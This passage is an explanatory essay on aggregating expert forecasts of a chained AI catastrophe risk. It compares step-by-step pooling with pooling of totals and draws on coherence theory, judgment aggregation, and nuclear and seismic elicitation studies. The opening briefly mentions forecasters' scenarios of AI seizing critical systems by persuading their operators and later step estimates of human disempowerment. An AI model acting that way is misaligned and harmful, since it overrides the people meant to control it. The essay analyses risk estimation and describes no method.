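The problem can also arise with real forecasters. The two critics looked at the reasons that participants gave in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In some, AI takes over critical systems by persuading the people who run them. In others, it accidentally wipes out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster, or it looks for resources in space and leaves the Earth alone. People imagining such different scenarios could give the same conditional probability for unrelated reasons.

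### Whether a panel has to be coherent

One might object that a panel's forecasts need not be consistent with each other, because a panel is not a single agent. A class has a median height and a median weight, even if no pupil has both. On this view, the superforecasters' 0.2% and 1% are both correct statistics about a group.

Dietrich and List distinguish two purposes for a collective opinion. It can be a compromise, which members adopt only when they act or speak for the group, or a consensus, which they all accept as their own. A set of survey medians is neither until someone relies on it. Hedden, in *Reasons, Coherence, and Group Rationality*, questions whether a group's beliefs should be a function of its members' beliefs at all. The alternative is for the group to believe whatever its available reasons best support. That may be good advice for a committee that can discuss its reasons,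 but it gives an analyst no formula for combining a spreadsheet of answers.

The reply to the objection is that whoever acts on the numbers has to be coherent. The usual argument for this uses bets. Skyrms's *Coherence* describes how the mathematician Bruno de Finetti treated a person's probability for an event as the value they place on a contract that pays one unit if the event happens. If those values break the laws of probability, a bettor can offer the person a set of contracts, called a Dutch book, that loses them money whatever happens.

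A contract that pays $1 million if the catastrophe happens is worth $10,000 at the superforecasters' direct estimate of 1%. Bets on the six steps, priced at the median estimate for each step, would reproduce the same payment for about $2,100. Someone who accepted both prices could buy the contract for $10,000 and sell the equivalent bets for $2,100, losing about $7,900 whether or not the catastrophe happened. Nobody could collect on a bet about human disempowerment, but the funder who values the same project at both 0.1 points and 0.5 points has the same problem.

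Russell and colleagues show how a board can lose money this way even when each director's probabilities are coherent. The board of Acme Corp is considering two factories, one for anvils and one for balloons. Half the directors give anvils a 2/3 chance of success and balloons 1/3, and the other half give the reverse. All of them think the two outcomes are independent. The board always uses the plain average of its directors' current probabilities.

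- A stockbroker offers a bet that costs $20,000 and pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Every director gives this a 5/9 chance, so the bet is worth about $20,560 and the board accepts.
- The anvil factory fails. The broker now offers a bet that costs $18,000 and pays $37,000 if the balloon factory fails too. The average probability of that is 1/2, so the bet is worth $18,500 and the board accepts again.

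Acme has paid $38,000 and will receive $37,000 whether or not balloons succeed. If the anvil factory had succeeded, the broker would have offered a bet on balloons succeeding, with the same result.

The board went wrong by returning to equal weights after the anvil factory failed. Its original averaged joint distribution gave balloons a 5/9 chance of success if anvils failed, because the failure shifts weight towards the directors who had thought it more likely. With those weights, the second bet is worth only about $16,400, and the board would have turned it down. Pool-then-multiply makes the same mistake by returning to equal weights at every step of a chain.

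A group can't avoid such losses for free. Russell and colleagues prove that no pooling rule can meet all of these conditions:

- it treats all members alike;
- it treats all outcomes alike;
- it keeps any probability that every member shares;
- it gives the same result whether the members update on new information before or after pooling.

Their proof uses an example with three outcomes, which we can read as a two-step chain.

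| | Breaks at step 1 | Breaks at step 2 | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 1/7 | 4/7 | 2/7 |
| Forecaster 2 | 4/7 | 1/7 | 2/7 |

Both forecasters put the risk at 2/7, so the group should too. Their probabilities for the other two outcomes are swapped, so treating the forecasters equally gives each of those outcomes 5/14. The group's probability for the second step, given the first, is then (2/7) / (9/14), or 4/9. But the forecasters' own answers for that step are 1/3 and 2/3. One forecaster's probability that the step happens is the other's probability that it doesn't, so equal treatment requires 1/2. The group has to give up either the agreed risk of 2/7 or equal weights on the second step.

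Averaging joint distributions gives up the equal weights. Logarithmic pooling over all four combinations of the two factories' outcomes also protects Acme, but it assigns a probability of 1/2 to exactly one factory succeeding, so the board rejects the first bet even though every director favours it. For a panel on catastrophic risk, overruling a total that everyone accepts seems worse than giving up equal weights.

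A coherent forecast can still be a bad one. Russell and colleagues also consider a rule that starts from fixed probabilities and takes into account only which outcomes the members rule out. The broker could never exploit a board that used this rule, but the board's forecasts would reflect almost nothing of what its directors think.

The person using the forecast can also correct the contradiction. Predd and colleagues describe an approach by Lindley and others that treats stated probabilities as noisy readings of an underlying coherent set. A reader could likewise use the superforecasters' 0.2% and 1% as evidence when forming a coherent estimate. A panel may publish whatever medians it likes, as the objection says, but each reader then has to resolve the contradiction, usually with less information than the organisers had.

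### Averaging whole distributions

The most direct fix is to average the members' joint distributions, which gives the reach-weighted steps. This requires a coherent set of answers from every person, and people seldom supply one unaided. In Osherson, Lane and colleagues' *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, college students estimated the chances of simple and complex weather events, and none of the students gave coherent answers. Coherence is easier with a chain of steps, because any six answers between 0% and 100% imply a total. But forecasters can still contradict themselves if the organisers also ask for the total directly. Kokotajlo's steps implied 44% and he stated 65%, so an analyst who wants his joint distribution has to decide which answers to believe.

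The method also rules out the median, which many panels choose because a few extreme answers can't move it far. It can also fail to use all the members' evidence. Dietrich and List discuss a case in which every member of the climate panel starts with a much lower probability for an event and raises it to 90%, each because of different private information. Together they have more evidence than any one of them, so the group's figure should be above 90%, but averaging keeps it at 90%. In *A theory of Bayesian groups*, Dietrich therefore extends the updating requirement to information that only one member learns, which panel members who work alone often have.

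### The nearest coherent numbers

Another repair starts from the contradictory numbers and changes them as little as possible. Osherson and Vardi (2006), in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, proposed it for panels whose members assess different but overlapping sets of events. If q₁ to qₙ are all the probabilities that the members stated, the method finds the coherent numbers p₁ to pₙ that minimise

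(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + … + (pₙ − qₙ)²

When every member is coherent and answers the same questions, this gives the ordinary average.

Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, illustrates the repair with two influenza experts. One of them, Amira, gives a pandemic in a certain year 50% and no pandemic 10%, which add up to only 60%. Adding 20 percentage points to each gives the nearest coherent pair, 70% and 30%. This pair is more accurate whatever happens. The sum of her squared errors falls from 0.26 to 0.18 if there is a pandemic and from 1.06 to 0.98 if there isn't. A theorem guarantees that any incoherent set of probabilities for events can be replaced by a coherent set that is more accurate whatever happens.

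The result depends on how we measure distance. Using a version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence multiplies both of Amira's numbers by the same factor, which gives 83% and 17%. The other expert, Benito, estimates 20% and 60%, which become 30% and 70% with squared distance or 25% and 75% with the divergence.

The result can also depend on whether we repair the experts' answers before or after averaging them. With squared distance, the average chance of a pandemic is 50% in either order. With the divergence, it is 54% if we repair first and 50% if we average first. Pettigrew proves that, within a broad family of distance measures, only squared distance always gives the same answer in both orders when the group uses arithmetic means. The same is true of the divergence when the group uses geometric pooling.

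The repair has done well on questions with known answers. Predd and colleagues tested it on five sets of forecasts, including 1,598 that business students made about ten stocks. The students' original answers had an average Brier score of 0.309. Plain averaging lowered it to 0.286, and the repair lowered it to 0.245. The repair also beat plain averaging on the other four sets. Another measure was the gap between the average probabilities given to true events and to false ones. On that measure, repairing each person's answers separately did better than combining everyone's in four of the five sets.

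Exact calculation can be very slow, because the number of combinations doubles with each event and passes a million at twenty events. Predd and colleagues instead made the forecasts coherent within groups of up to three events, going through the groups repeatedly. This took about ten seconds for the stock forecasts, compared with several hours for an earlier method. A six-step chain is small enough that speed doesn't matter.

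It is hard to decide which of the superforecasters' medians to adjust. The table gives four ways to reconcile the six steps with the total.

| Repair | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (published medians) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Smallest squared change in the percentages | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5.03% | 40% | 0.21% |
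| Smallest squared change in log odds | 82% | 90% | 63% | 33% | 8% | 47% | 0.58% |
| Smallest squared change in the running products and total | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5.5% | 100% | 0.58% |
| Total kept, only disempowerment changed | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 24% | 40% | 1% |

If changes are measured in percentage points, almost the whole adjustment falls on the total, which in effect discards the direct forecast. Lowering the total from 1% to 0.21% is a change of less than one point, whereas raising the disempowerment estimate until the steps multiply to 1% would take 19 points. In log odds, a change from 1% to 0.5% is large, so the adjustment spreads over the steps and the total.

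In the version with running products, the medians imply a 0.5% chance of reaching disempowerment, which is lower than the 1% stated for the catastrophe that would follow it. The smallest change that removes this contradiction raises the first figure and lowers the second until both are 0.58%, which oddly makes catastrophe certain once disempowerment happens. Yet this is the version that the accuracy theorem covers, because running products are probabilities of events. The theorem doesn't automatically extend to changes in conditional steps. It also guarantees only that the new numbers are more accurate than the contradictory ones, and many other coherent sets could be closer to the truth.

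The last row is based on the assumption that the superforecasters judged the total better than the steps. Disempowerment is the only step that could be raised enough to close the gap alone, since any other would have to exceed 100%. Dietrich and List, however, doubt that a group's probability for "snow or wind" should depend only on what members say about that combination, and not on their views about snow and about wind. By the same reasoning, the steps should take priority over a stated total. But snow and wind may have little to do with each other, whereas the steps towards a catastrophe belong to one story that a forecaster may judge better as a whole.

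The coherent repair lets experts skip questions, which *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* presents as a practical benefit. But skipping a question can change the result even when the expert's other answers determine the missing one. In an example from *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017), one expert gives three exclusive outcomes 30%, 60% and 10%. Another gives the first two 20% and 60% and leaves the third blank, though it can only be 20%. The group's figure for the third outcome is 15% if we fill in the blank and 12.5% if we don't.

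The example's proposed remedy is to fill each gap with the middle of the range that the person's other answers allow. This can attribute estimates to people that they never gave. Suppose the three outcomes are that a chain breaks at the first step, breaks later, or ends in catastrophe, and someone says only that the first has a 50% chance. The remedy would record that person's estimate for catastrophe as 25%. *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions* (Pettigrew 2022) considers four other proposals for such panels and rejects them all.

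### Separate camps and individual answers

Organisers can also report each camp's estimates separately, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with its sceptical and concerned groups. But this works best when forecasters fall into clear camps, and on many panels they don't.

Carlsmith's nine reviewers have no obvious dividing line between the concerned camp and the rest. The concerned camp's average is 28% if it includes everyone above 10%, and 37% if it includes only those above 20%. Sorting people by profession can leave even more disagreement within each group. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of the AI experts gave extinction risks from 0.25% to 12%. A camp's medians can also contradict each other, so they still need to be checked when camps are reported separately.

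Publishing each forecaster's full set of answers, with names removed where necessary, lets readers try any of these repairs. Carlsmith's spreadsheet let readers test a safeguard against each reviewer's own forecast, which they could not have done with medians alone.

Rows are less convenient than a headline number, and two readers may get different totals from them. They can also expose people who took part expecting anonymity, since a distinctive set of answers may be recognisable without a name. And a row would not show that Otto was thinking of brain emulation when he answered 12% unless the organisers published a sentence or two of his reasoning next to the number.

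## When pooling each step separately is the better choice

Pooling the forecasters' estimates for each step and then multiplying gives the right total when their answers are imperfect estimates of one correct probability for each step. If instead each forecaster holds a different account of the world and one of those accounts is right, the correct method is to multiply each forecaster's own steps first and then pool the totals. The same answers can fit either description, so the choice depends on why the forecasters disagree.

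### Errors and rival accounts

Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.5 for each of two steps, so the correct overall probability is 0.25. On each step, half of a large panel answers 0.9 and the other half answers 0.1. The average for each step is 0.5, and multiplying the two averages gives the correct 0.25.

The average of the members' totals depends on how their errors on the two steps are related. If the errors are unrelated, the totals also average 0.25. But if the people who err upwards on one step also err upwards on the other, everyone's answers match either Ann's or Ben's, and the totals average 0.41. The extra 0.16 is the covariance between the errors on the two steps, and recruiting more people whose errors are related in the same way would not reduce it.

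Now suppose the same answers come from two theories of AI development. One theory implies 0.9 for each step, the other implies 0.1, and each has a 50% chance of being right. The correct total is then 0.41, as it was for the bent coin.

| Why the answers differ | Correct total | Pool-then-multiply | Multiply-then-pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors on the two steps | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Errors in the same direction on both steps | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
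| Two theories, one of which is right | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

If the differences between forecasters are errors, the argument for weighting by reach also fails. Ben loses most of his weight on the second step because he answered 0.1 on the first. If that answer was a slip, it is no reason to distrust his next one, and giving Ann 90% of the weight turns a correct average of 0.5 into 0.82.

Small panels keep some of the bias even when the analyst pools each step first. If n people are drawn at random from a population in which each person errs in the same direction on both steps, the expected result of pooling and then multiplying is 0.25 + 0.16/n, which is 0.33 for two people and about 0.27 for nine. The expected average of their totals is 0.41 for a panel of any size.

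Pooling each step first has an advantage even when the errors are unrelated, because averaging reduces each error before multiplication compounds it. For example, ten people might estimate six steps that each have a correct probability of 0.5, with the same errors as before. The correct total is 1.6%. Pooling each step and then multiplying gives a result with a standard deviation of about 1.0 percentage point around that figure, compared with about 2.1 points for the average of the ten totals.

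All this assumes that the errors at each step balance out, which is unlikely when the probability is near 0% or 100%. If the evidence supports 98%, an estimate can be at most 2 points too high but up to 98 points too low. Averages therefore tend to be too low for very likely steps and too high for very unlikely ones.

Real panels probably contain both errors and rival accounts. If the two are unrelated in a two-step chain, the covariance between the steps is the sum of a part from errors and a part from accounts. The correct total is then the product of the step averages plus the part from accounts. If accounts explained half of Ann and Ben's gap, the correct total would be 0.33. For Carlsmith's nine reviewers, the same reasoning suggests a group total between 5.6% and 11.2%, as long as errors and accounts both push the total upwards.

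### Evidence that could separate them

Comparing people's own chains with chains that mix several people's answers shows how large the covariance is, but not what causes it. Carlsmith's estimate varied with his mood, and a gloomy mood during a single sitting could raise all six answers at once. Asking the same people again, with each step on a different day, would help, because any covariance that disappeared would have been error.

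A lasting habit would survive that test. To detect one, organisers could add questions with known answers on unrelated subjects. Someone who also overestimates on those probably tends to overestimate in general, whatever they believe about AI.

If forecasters' estimates are correlated because of their theories about AI, the correlations should be between steps that depend on the same facts. A habit of giving high estimates should produce correlations between all the steps. In Froolow's survey, most of the significant correlations involved the difficulty of building safe systems. This suggests something more specific than general optimism or pessimism, although 42 respondents are too few to be confident.

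Discussion can also remove some errors. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues explain how to use experts when estimating earthquake danger in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (1997). They distinguish real scientific disagreement from unintentional disagreement, which comes from confusion and differences in wording. In their workshops, tracing the sources of disagreement showed that the experts already agreed on many points.

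The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptical and concerned groups remained far apart on AI risk after eight weeks of discussion, which is fairly good evidence that their disagreement came from rival accounts of the risk rather than from errors. However, the 22 participants came from opposite ends of the debate, so errors may explain more of the disagreement on an ordinary panel.

Experts' own uncertainty ranges give a weaker indication. In SaferAI's study of cybercrime, Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group average. Experts would do this if they took the distance as a sign that they might be wrong. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts and averaged 0.38. The experts with low correlations may have had reasons to trust their own accounts, or they may have been overconfident.

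Researchers have more control when the panel consists of language models. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes a system in which models play both the experts and the mediator. Its users can keep a simulated expert's earlier answers in view when asking about the next quantity, which makes related estimates more coherent, or wipe them so that each estimate is independent of the earlier answers. Running the same chain both ways would show how much of the covariance comes from carrying one answer over to the next, though any bias built into the model would remain in both runs.

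### Specialists, missing answers and habits

Pool-then-multiply can use estimates from people who understand only one step. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses partial expertise in a similar way, but for separate risks rather than steps in a chain. Its 272 experts chose their areas of expertise from 24 kinds of risk and, for most questions, rated only those areas.

But the benefit comes from choosing the right person for each step, so plain averaging loses it. Suppose an engineer knows that the first step has a probability of 20% and guesses 50% for the second, while a lawyer guesses 50% for the first and knows that the second has a probability of 10%.

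| Method | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the specialist's answer for each step | 20% × 10% | 2% |
| Average the two people's totals | average of 10% and 5% | 7.5% |
| Average each step, then multiply | 35% × 30% | 10.5% |

Averaging each step equally does worst here, because it mixes each specialist's knowledge with the other's guess. Pooling each step before multiplying helps only if the analyst gives different people more weight on different steps. The ordinary method of multiplying first and then pooling doesn't allow this, because it gives each person a single weight for the whole chain.

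Specialists may also picture different earlier events, as Nora and Otto did. Murray and colleagues warn in their methodology paper that the combined result may then fail to describe any coherent scenario. Organisers can reduce this problem by giving everyone the same written description of the earlier steps.

Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) went further and thought that experts who know both the risk in question and AI development are rare but necessary for meaningful estimates. If they are right, a panel of specialists in individual steps is a poor substitute for such experts.

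Missing answers are a more straightforward reason to pool each step separately. If 40 people each have an independent 10% chance of skipping each of six questions, only about 21 of them will answer all six. Multiply-then-pool needs all six answers from each person, so it would drop nearly half the panel when only a tenth of the answers were missing.

The analyst can use those answers and still account for the covariance. For two steps, the analyst can average everyone's answers to each step, multiply the averages, and add the covariance estimated from the people who answered both. This assumes that people who skip questions resemble those who don't, which may be wrong if, for example, sceptics stop answering once a chain reaches steps they find absurd.

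Mixing people's answers also keeps one person's habitual optimism or repeated reasoning errors from affecting every step of a chain. The lower mean from the mixed chains is the better figure if the people with high totals in Froolow's survey were making the same mistake at every step, but if they had a consistent view of how AI will develop, mixing discarded part of it.

Pooling each step separately also doesn't correct the step averages. If most of the panel is too optimistic, every average will be too low, and so will their product. When a forecaster has a known bias, it is better to measure it on questions with known answers and adjust that person's estimates before multiplying. This removes the bias without discarding the connections the forecaster sees between the steps.

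### Votes on premises and conclusions

Legal theorists and philosophers have studied a similar choice for groups that vote yes or no. In an example from Kornhauser and Sager (1993), which Mongin presents in lecture slides, three judges must decide whether a defendant owes compensation. The law requires compensation only if the contract was valid and the defendant broke it.

| | Contract broken | Contract valid | Compensation due |
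|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Under the premise-based procedure, the judges vote on the two sub-questions and draw the conclusion from the results, so the defendant must pay. Under the conclusion-based procedure, they vote directly on compensation, and the defendant wins. The first procedure corresponds to pool-then-multiply and the second to multiply-then-pool.

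List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee consistent group judgements on connected questions of this kind if it treats all members alike and decides every question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question. A group therefore has to give some questions priority over others, or depart from these conditions in some other way.

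In *Democratic answers to complex questions*, Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006) asked which procedure is more likely to find the truth. They used Condorcet's jury theorem, under which the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, provided that voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong.

Which procedure is better depends on what the group wants, as Rabinowicz and Bovens (2004) also found in *Democracy and Argument*. The premise-based procedure is always better at reaching the right conclusion for the right reasons. If only the conclusion matters, the premise-based procedure is still usually more reliable, but the conclusion-based procedure sometimes does better.

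For example, suppose there are two yes-or-no sub-questions, and all four combinations of true answers are equally likely. Each member judges each sub-question independently, with the same chance of being right.

| Members | Chance of being right on a sub-question | Right conclusion, premise-based | Right conclusion, conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 71% | 73% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 89% |
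| 101 | 60% | 98% | 75% |

A member votes yes on the conclusion only after answering yes to both sub-questions, so the conclusion-based procedure leans towards no. In this example, no is the right answer in three cases out of four, so this lean slightly helps a panel of three weak judges. With 101 members, it becomes a serious fault, because when the right answer to both sub-questions is yes, only about 36% of members will answer yes to both, and the majority almost always reaches the wrong conclusion.

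If the three weak judges need to be right for the right reasons, they do better by voting on each sub-question separately. Their majority votes are right on both sub-questions 42% of the time, while at least two of the three judges each get both right only 30% of the time.

These results give some support to pool-then-multiply, but they depend on the assumption that members make independent errors about a true answer. So we can't use them to determine whether a panel's disagreement on AI consists of errors or rival accounts. Forecasters who have read the same research are also unlikely to err independently.

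The large advantage with 101 members mostly disappears when people give probabilities and the analyst uses arithmetic means. Unlike a vote, a probability records how close a member was to voting the other way. If the errors are unrelated and average zero, both orders approach the correct total as the panel grows.

A median works more like a majority vote, so one dissenter has little effect on it. In the earlier example of five people who each doubted a different step, the step medians multiplied to 59%, but the median of the five totals was about 3%. If each person's doubt was a careless error, the other four were right about that step, and 59% is the better figure. If each doubt came from a rival theory, every theory implies a total of about 3%, so the group's estimate should also be about 3%.

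### Nuclear and earthquake studies

Engineers have faced the same choice for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Severe Accident Risks*, published in 1990 and usually known as NUREG-1150, assessed five American nuclear power plants. Its analysis followed an accident from damage to the reactor core, through the possible failure of the containment building, to the release of radioactive material and its effects on people outside the plant.

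For many stages, the analysts relied on panels of experts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has one report on events inside the reactor vessel, such as hydrogen production, and another on structural questions, such as the pressure at which the containment fails. Both reports give each expert's probability distribution for an issue and explain how project staff combined them. The staff thus pooled the experts' distributions issue by issue, before calculating the overall risk. Because different panels covered different subjects, the staff did not have a complete set of answers from each expert to carry through the whole calculation.

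Experts still multiplied some probabilities before the study pooled their estimates. To estimate leaks from the pumps that circulate cooling water, three experts used the same event tree, a branching diagram of possible events, for a single pump. One of them also worked through another tree for all three pumps together. An expert could therefore assess closely related events together within an issue, even though the study pooled each issue separately.

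This is a sensible compromise when most of the dependence lies within issues. Disagreement is also easier to treat as error when the subject is the strength of a containment building, because the building has an actual failure pressure that better tests could reveal. The correct probability that AI systems will disempower humanity can't be tested directly.

Earthquake specialists faced a harder version of the problem. According to later guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, two large studies in the 1980s produced significantly different estimates of the earthquake danger to American nuclear sites. Budnitz and colleagues, who made up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), concluded that such differences came mainly from procedures rather than from the science.

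The SSHAC guidance doesn't prescribe one level of pooling for every study. Budnitz and colleagues note that analysts typically choose whether to combine experts' predictions of ground motion, their estimates of the overall hazard, or both. The guidance puts less emphasis on this choice than on how the experts interact and whether the combined result represents the wider scientific community.

They also warn against averaging the experts' estimates with equal weights by default. Equal weights require the experts to be equally credible, and either fully independent (which is virtually impossible) or equally dependent on each other. Without those conditions, a single indefensibly high probability can dominate the average. This is a reason to be cautious about averages of totals like the reviewers' 11.2%, most of which came from two people. But the committee called a view an "outlier" only if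 logic and data didn't support it well, so a high estimate isn't an outlier just because it is high.

The guidance also gives an example in which treating parameters separately causes trouble. Seismologists describe how often earthquakes occur with two numbers, a and b. The yearly number of earthquakes of at least magnitude M is

10^(a − b × M)

Suppose one expert gives a = 3 and b = 0.8, and another gives a = 4 and b = 1. Both expect 0.1 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more per year. If an analyst takes a from one expert and b from the other, the rate is 1 per year with a = 4 and b = 0.8, or 0.01 with a = 3 and b = 1. Averaging over all four combinations gives about 0.3 per year, three times the rate both experts expect. Budnitz and colleagues say that a study has to specify how the two parameters are correlated, and that experts should see what their answers imply before finalizing those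 answers.

The committee's most useful advice for AI panels may be to treat experts as evaluators, who consider how likely each theory is, rather than as advocates, who answer from the one they favour. At its workshops, experts disagreed about which ground-motion model they would use if they could use only one, but their answers were very similar when they distributed weights across the models.

This could make the order of pooling matter much less. Suppose Ann's and Ben's views become two theories. Each step has a probability of 0.9 under the first and 0.1 under the second. One evaluator gives the first theory a 60% chance of being right, and another gives it 40%.

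| | Step 1 | Step 2, given step 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | 58% | 84.5% | 49% |
| Evaluator 2 | 42% | 78.6% | 33% |
| Average | 50% | 81.5% | 41% |

Pooling each step and then multiplying now gives 40.8%, almost the same as the 41% from averaging the totals. The gap was 16 percentage points when Ann and Ben answered as advocates. Pooling the steps loses very little here because each evaluator's second answer already accounts for how the first step would make the first theory more likely.

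### SaferAI's cyberattack models

Murray and colleagues took the opposite approach from the nuclear study in SaferAI's 2025 models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. They built nine models and recruited human experts to estimate the effect of AI in one of them, the model of a ransomware attack on a small company. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached, nine agreed to take part.

The experts estimated ten factors at five levels of AI capability, so each expert made 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons. They gave each attack step a probability that assumed the previous step had succeeded. After an online discussion, they made a second round of estimates.

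The researchers pooled the experts' estimates only at the level of total harm, to capture the uncertainty in correlated estimates. According to the methodology paper by Murray and colleagues, the same people answered every question because estimating some parameters helps experts estimate others in the same model.

Keeping each expert's answers together preserves the experts' mistakes as well as their theories. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for one factor at every level of capability. If the first figure was a mistake, every total calculated from it would be too low. Asking the expert to check the figure would be better than mixing it with other people's answers, which would spread the error.

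*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* takes a different approach partly because it has a different purpose. Its method lets analysts update the pooled distribution for each quantity as new data arrive, which is convenient when data exist for only some steps. Analysts who keep the experts separate can use new data too, but they should also give more weight to the experts whose answers fitted the data better.

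For the other eight attack models, SaferAI relied on language models playing cybersecurity experts. The methodology paper describes taking the arithmetic mean of five simulated experts' estimates for each parameter, which is pooling step by step. Its later rule of drawing all factors from one expert at a time makes no exception for simulated experts, so the two descriptions are not fully consistent.

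Averaging each step is easier to defend for these personas than for the human panel. All five ran on the same model, and their answers varied less than the human experts' did in the ransomware comparison, so their differences may be mostly noise. If so, averaging each step would reduce that noise without discarding rival accounts, but it wouldn't correct any bias in the model.
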